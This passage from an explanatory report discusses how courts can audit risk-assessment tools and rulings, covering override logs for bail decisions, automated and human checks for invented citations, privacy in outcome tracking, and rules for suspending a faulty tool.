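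Statisticians are working on other approaches. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which is designed to tell whether a model or something else caused a change in the data. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a model in steps while keeping its error within set limits, even though its predictions influence outcomes. The researchers tested it on predictions of credit default. Lenders can observe repayment more easily than courts can observe what a detained person would have done.

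### Override logs

An override log records the tool's recommendation, the decision, the reason for any difference between them, and a code identifying the judge. It doesn't require data on outcomes, so a court can start comparing cases almost immediately.

After Kentucky's law, roughly 47% of white defendants and 39% of Black defendants got lenient bail. A gap that size reaches three standard errors with about 670 defendants in each group, and a statewide log of bail decisions by race would probably have contained that many within months. Comparing counties and judges would have taken more cases, but that comparison was needed to show that most of the gap came from differences between judges. In Virginia, a similar log of sentences by age would have shown judges reducing sentences for young people whom the tool rated as high risk.

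The number of overrides alone does not show whether a tool works. Dutch probation officers agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases while its formulas were wrong. The direction of their disagreements might have been more useful. If officers had often lowered the scores of non-prisoners and raised those of long-term prisoners, someone might have asked why. But this pattern would not have appeared if officers were mostly accepting the score they had just seen.

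Reasons also need to be specific enough to compare. Kentucky accepted "flight risk" as a reason, which could mean anything from a hearing missed years ago to a ticket out of the country.

### Checking citations before filing

Software can look up each case in a legal database and compare quotations with the original text. These checks could catch invented cases and false quotations, which made up about three-quarters of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis. The remaining quarter were real cases whose contents were misdescribed, and a human has to read the cases to catch those errors.

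Reading a random sample of citations gives limited protection. The New Jersey opinion misstated the outcomes of three real cases. If a ruling cites 40 cases and misdescribes three, someone who reads five at random has a 34% chance of finding at least one error. Reading ten raises the chance to 59%. A better plan is to read every case the result depends on and a sample of the others. The court could also have someone outside the judge's office read all the citations in a few rulings each month to learn how often its normal checks fail.

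An automated check also raises false alarms, because databases don't contain every real decision. If the check cannot find 5% of genuine cases, a ruling with 40 genuine citations will produce two unnecessary warnings on average. Staff need to resolve each one by finding a copy of the decision. If they learn to click past warnings, an invented case will get through.

An electronic filing system that rejects any ruling without a completed citation check could prevent staff from skipping the review, as they did in New Jersey and Mississippi. When a lawyer drafts the order, as in the Georgia murder case, the court should run the check before the judge signs. Any later edit should require a new check.

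### Costs and privacy

Testing OxRec with invented people would probably have taken a few days, including the hand calculations, and would have used no personal data. Scoring real files twice takes more staff time and gives another employee access to a defendant's record, although that person may already have access for other work.

Calibration charts require much more. Someone has to keep the scores for years, match them with later court records and deal with missing data, the main difficulty in New Mexico's study. A county that scores 500 people a year would need 21 months to collect 860 cases, and then have to wait another two years for the last outcomes. Counties could combine their data, but they would have to use the same definitions and check for differences between counties.

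Following people also creates a new file of sensitive information, such as their addictions, mental health problems and later arrests. A separate research office could replace names with codes and delete the key once it has matched the records. It should also bar police and prosecutors from using the file, since a project meant to protect defendants could otherwise become another way to investigate them.

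### Incident reports and when to stop

An incident report should record who noticed a possible error, which version of the tool was in use, who else may be affected, and the deadline for correcting it. Glenn Rodríguez's prison had no deadline for rescoring him. The report should also prompt staff to check other forms for the same mistake.

The organisation should decide in advance when to stop using a tool, because the people who run it will have reasons to keep using it once a problem appears. The rule can be strict when the evidence is certain. If software gives the wrong score to an invented person used as a test case, the organisation should immediately stop using it for everyone the fault may affect.

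The Dutch service feared that suspending OxRec would cause disruption, and the Inspectorate had not investigated the effects of a suspension. But officers could have relied on their structured questionnaire, as they later did. The formula was also public, so the service could probably have calculated correct scores in a spreadsheet while programmers repaired the software.

An alarm from outcome data warrants more caution because it may be due to chance or to a change outside the tool. Feng and colleagues recommend that a dedicated quality team investigate. In the nausea example, the possible causes included a new policy on medication, a different mix of patients and the pandemic's effect on people's health. A court might find that police had changed their patrols or that a reminder programme had begun, and each would require a different correction.

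A court could warn judges as soon as an alarm occurs and allow a month to investigate. If the error exceeds five points and nobody can explain or correct it by then, the court would suspend the score. These limits are only examples, and they should be stricter for a score that can lead to detention than for one that only leads to a reminder. The court also has to consider how well judges decide without the tool, because suspending a somewhat inaccurate score can make decisions worse.

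If a ruling contains an invented citation, stopping means withdrawing the ruling and checking other recent work by the same people. Someone outside the judge's office should then read every case cited in the replacement, because the replacement ruling in Mississippi also contained an invented citation.
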